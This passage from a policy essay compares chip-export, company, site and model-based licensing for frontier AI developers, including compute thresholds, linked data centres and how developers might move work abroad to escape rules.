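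Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold. At the speed in the example, they would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far below the frontier.

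The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. The four-site split would not avoid a rule like this. But it may be hard to say which sites count as linked, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether theirs do. Data centres that already provided this much power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until the middle of February 2027.

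The rule is limited as a safety measure because it depends on the customer's nationality, not on what the customer does. An American developer could rent the same chips in the same building and train a reckless model without needing this licence. But the drafting would be useful in a safety law. The rule counts linked sites together, takes account of a subsidiary's parent company, and works in other countries because the United States controls the supply of chips.

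### The case for licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations, rather than to particular models or uses of AI. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

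Much of their case is about how hard it is to count operations. If one model writes the training data for another, should that work count towards the second model's total? If a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, do the lost operations count? What if a model keeps learning after its release? A law could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold.

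Measuring training compute can also leave out some of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was better at mathematics and programming than many larger models, partly because it spent more time working through each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used far less computing power than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover models with specified dangerous abilities, but then a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to look for them.

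Their most persuasive argument concerns dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a new training method that lets a hostile government build its own powerful system. An employee might sabotage the software that monitors models, or the directors might quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models might be dangerous only together, if one can act on its own and the other can provide information about biological weapons. A government test of each finished model would probably miss all of these dangers, and so would an inspection of the data centre.

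Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because bad management can quickly make a safe product risky. Approving the product makes more sense for drugs, since what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. A developer that constantly updates its models and uses some of them to build or guard others is more like the bank.

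Regulating the company rather than the training site leaves open how strict the rules should be. The lightest version would only require disclosure. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences for particular sites and continuous inspection, so regulating the company doesn't rule out inspecting its buildings.

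### Where the company test falls short

People who prefer to regulate models can reply that spending is also a rough guide to danger. The example run costs about $140 million at $2 a chip-hour. A company could do seven such runs in a year for $980 million in chip costs, just under the suggested limit, though salaries and failed experiments would push its total spending over. A smaller company that did only one or two would be well below the limit, whereas a rule about models would apply from the first run.

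Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how governments should deal with such developers. They mention a compromise in which training one model with 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. That would cover the smaller company in the example and still let the regulator examine staff, security and management, but it would also bring back some of the arguments about what to count.

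Another objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies, just as it could divide a run among several sites. The law has more experience with divided companies. Banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and courts can sometimes look behind a company to its owners. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be fairly obvious if one suddenly created many subsidiaries.

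A stronger reply from supporters of site licences is that a regulator of companies depends heavily on what the companies tell it. Kryś and colleagues point out that new training methods change how developers can use chips but do not remove the need for huge numbers of them. The chips are physical objects, so somebody can still check them.

A regulator could license the company and require it to list every site it uses, including rented ones. The landlords would separately report how many chips each tenant had and for how long. If a developer declared 40,000 chips and its four landlords reported 25,000 each, the regulator would know something was wrong. The FRONTIER Act's register would not allow this comparison, because it does not record training sites. The Sanders–Casar bill would reportedly let officials into data centres, so they could at least count the chips themselves.

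| What the law covers | What it is good for | What it misses | If the work moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Preventing theft, counting chips, switching off a run | Copies of the model, and the developer's testing and management | The regulator loses the site |
| Company | Staff, security, and all models, including unreleased ones | Developers below the threshold, and volunteer networks | The law can still bind a company based at home |
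| Model | A dangerous model from a developer of any size | Dangers that come from the organisation or from several models together | The government can still restrict sales at home |
| Chips | Use of exported chips in other countries | What an approved customer trains | The rule still applies while developers need those chips |

A site licence would be the easiest kind to escape by moving abroad. An American developer that disliked the conditions of its licence for a Texas site could rent chips in Norway and might be training there within a few weeks, without an American licence. A company licence would still apply to the developer in Norway. American inspectors would have no right to enter the Norwegian building, but the regulator could make access a condition of the licence, and the developer would then have to find a landlord who agreed to let them in.

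A company could also move its headquarters, though that is slower and more expensive. The law could still cover the models the company sold in the country, as the European Union's rules do, but perhaps not those it used only internally.

None of these licences would do much about a Chinese developer that trained a model in China on Chinese chips and published the weights. The chip rule might delay such a model by making computing power scarcer. But once the weights were online, anyone in the United States could download them, and the American government could do little about how the model was made unless China agreed to similar rules.
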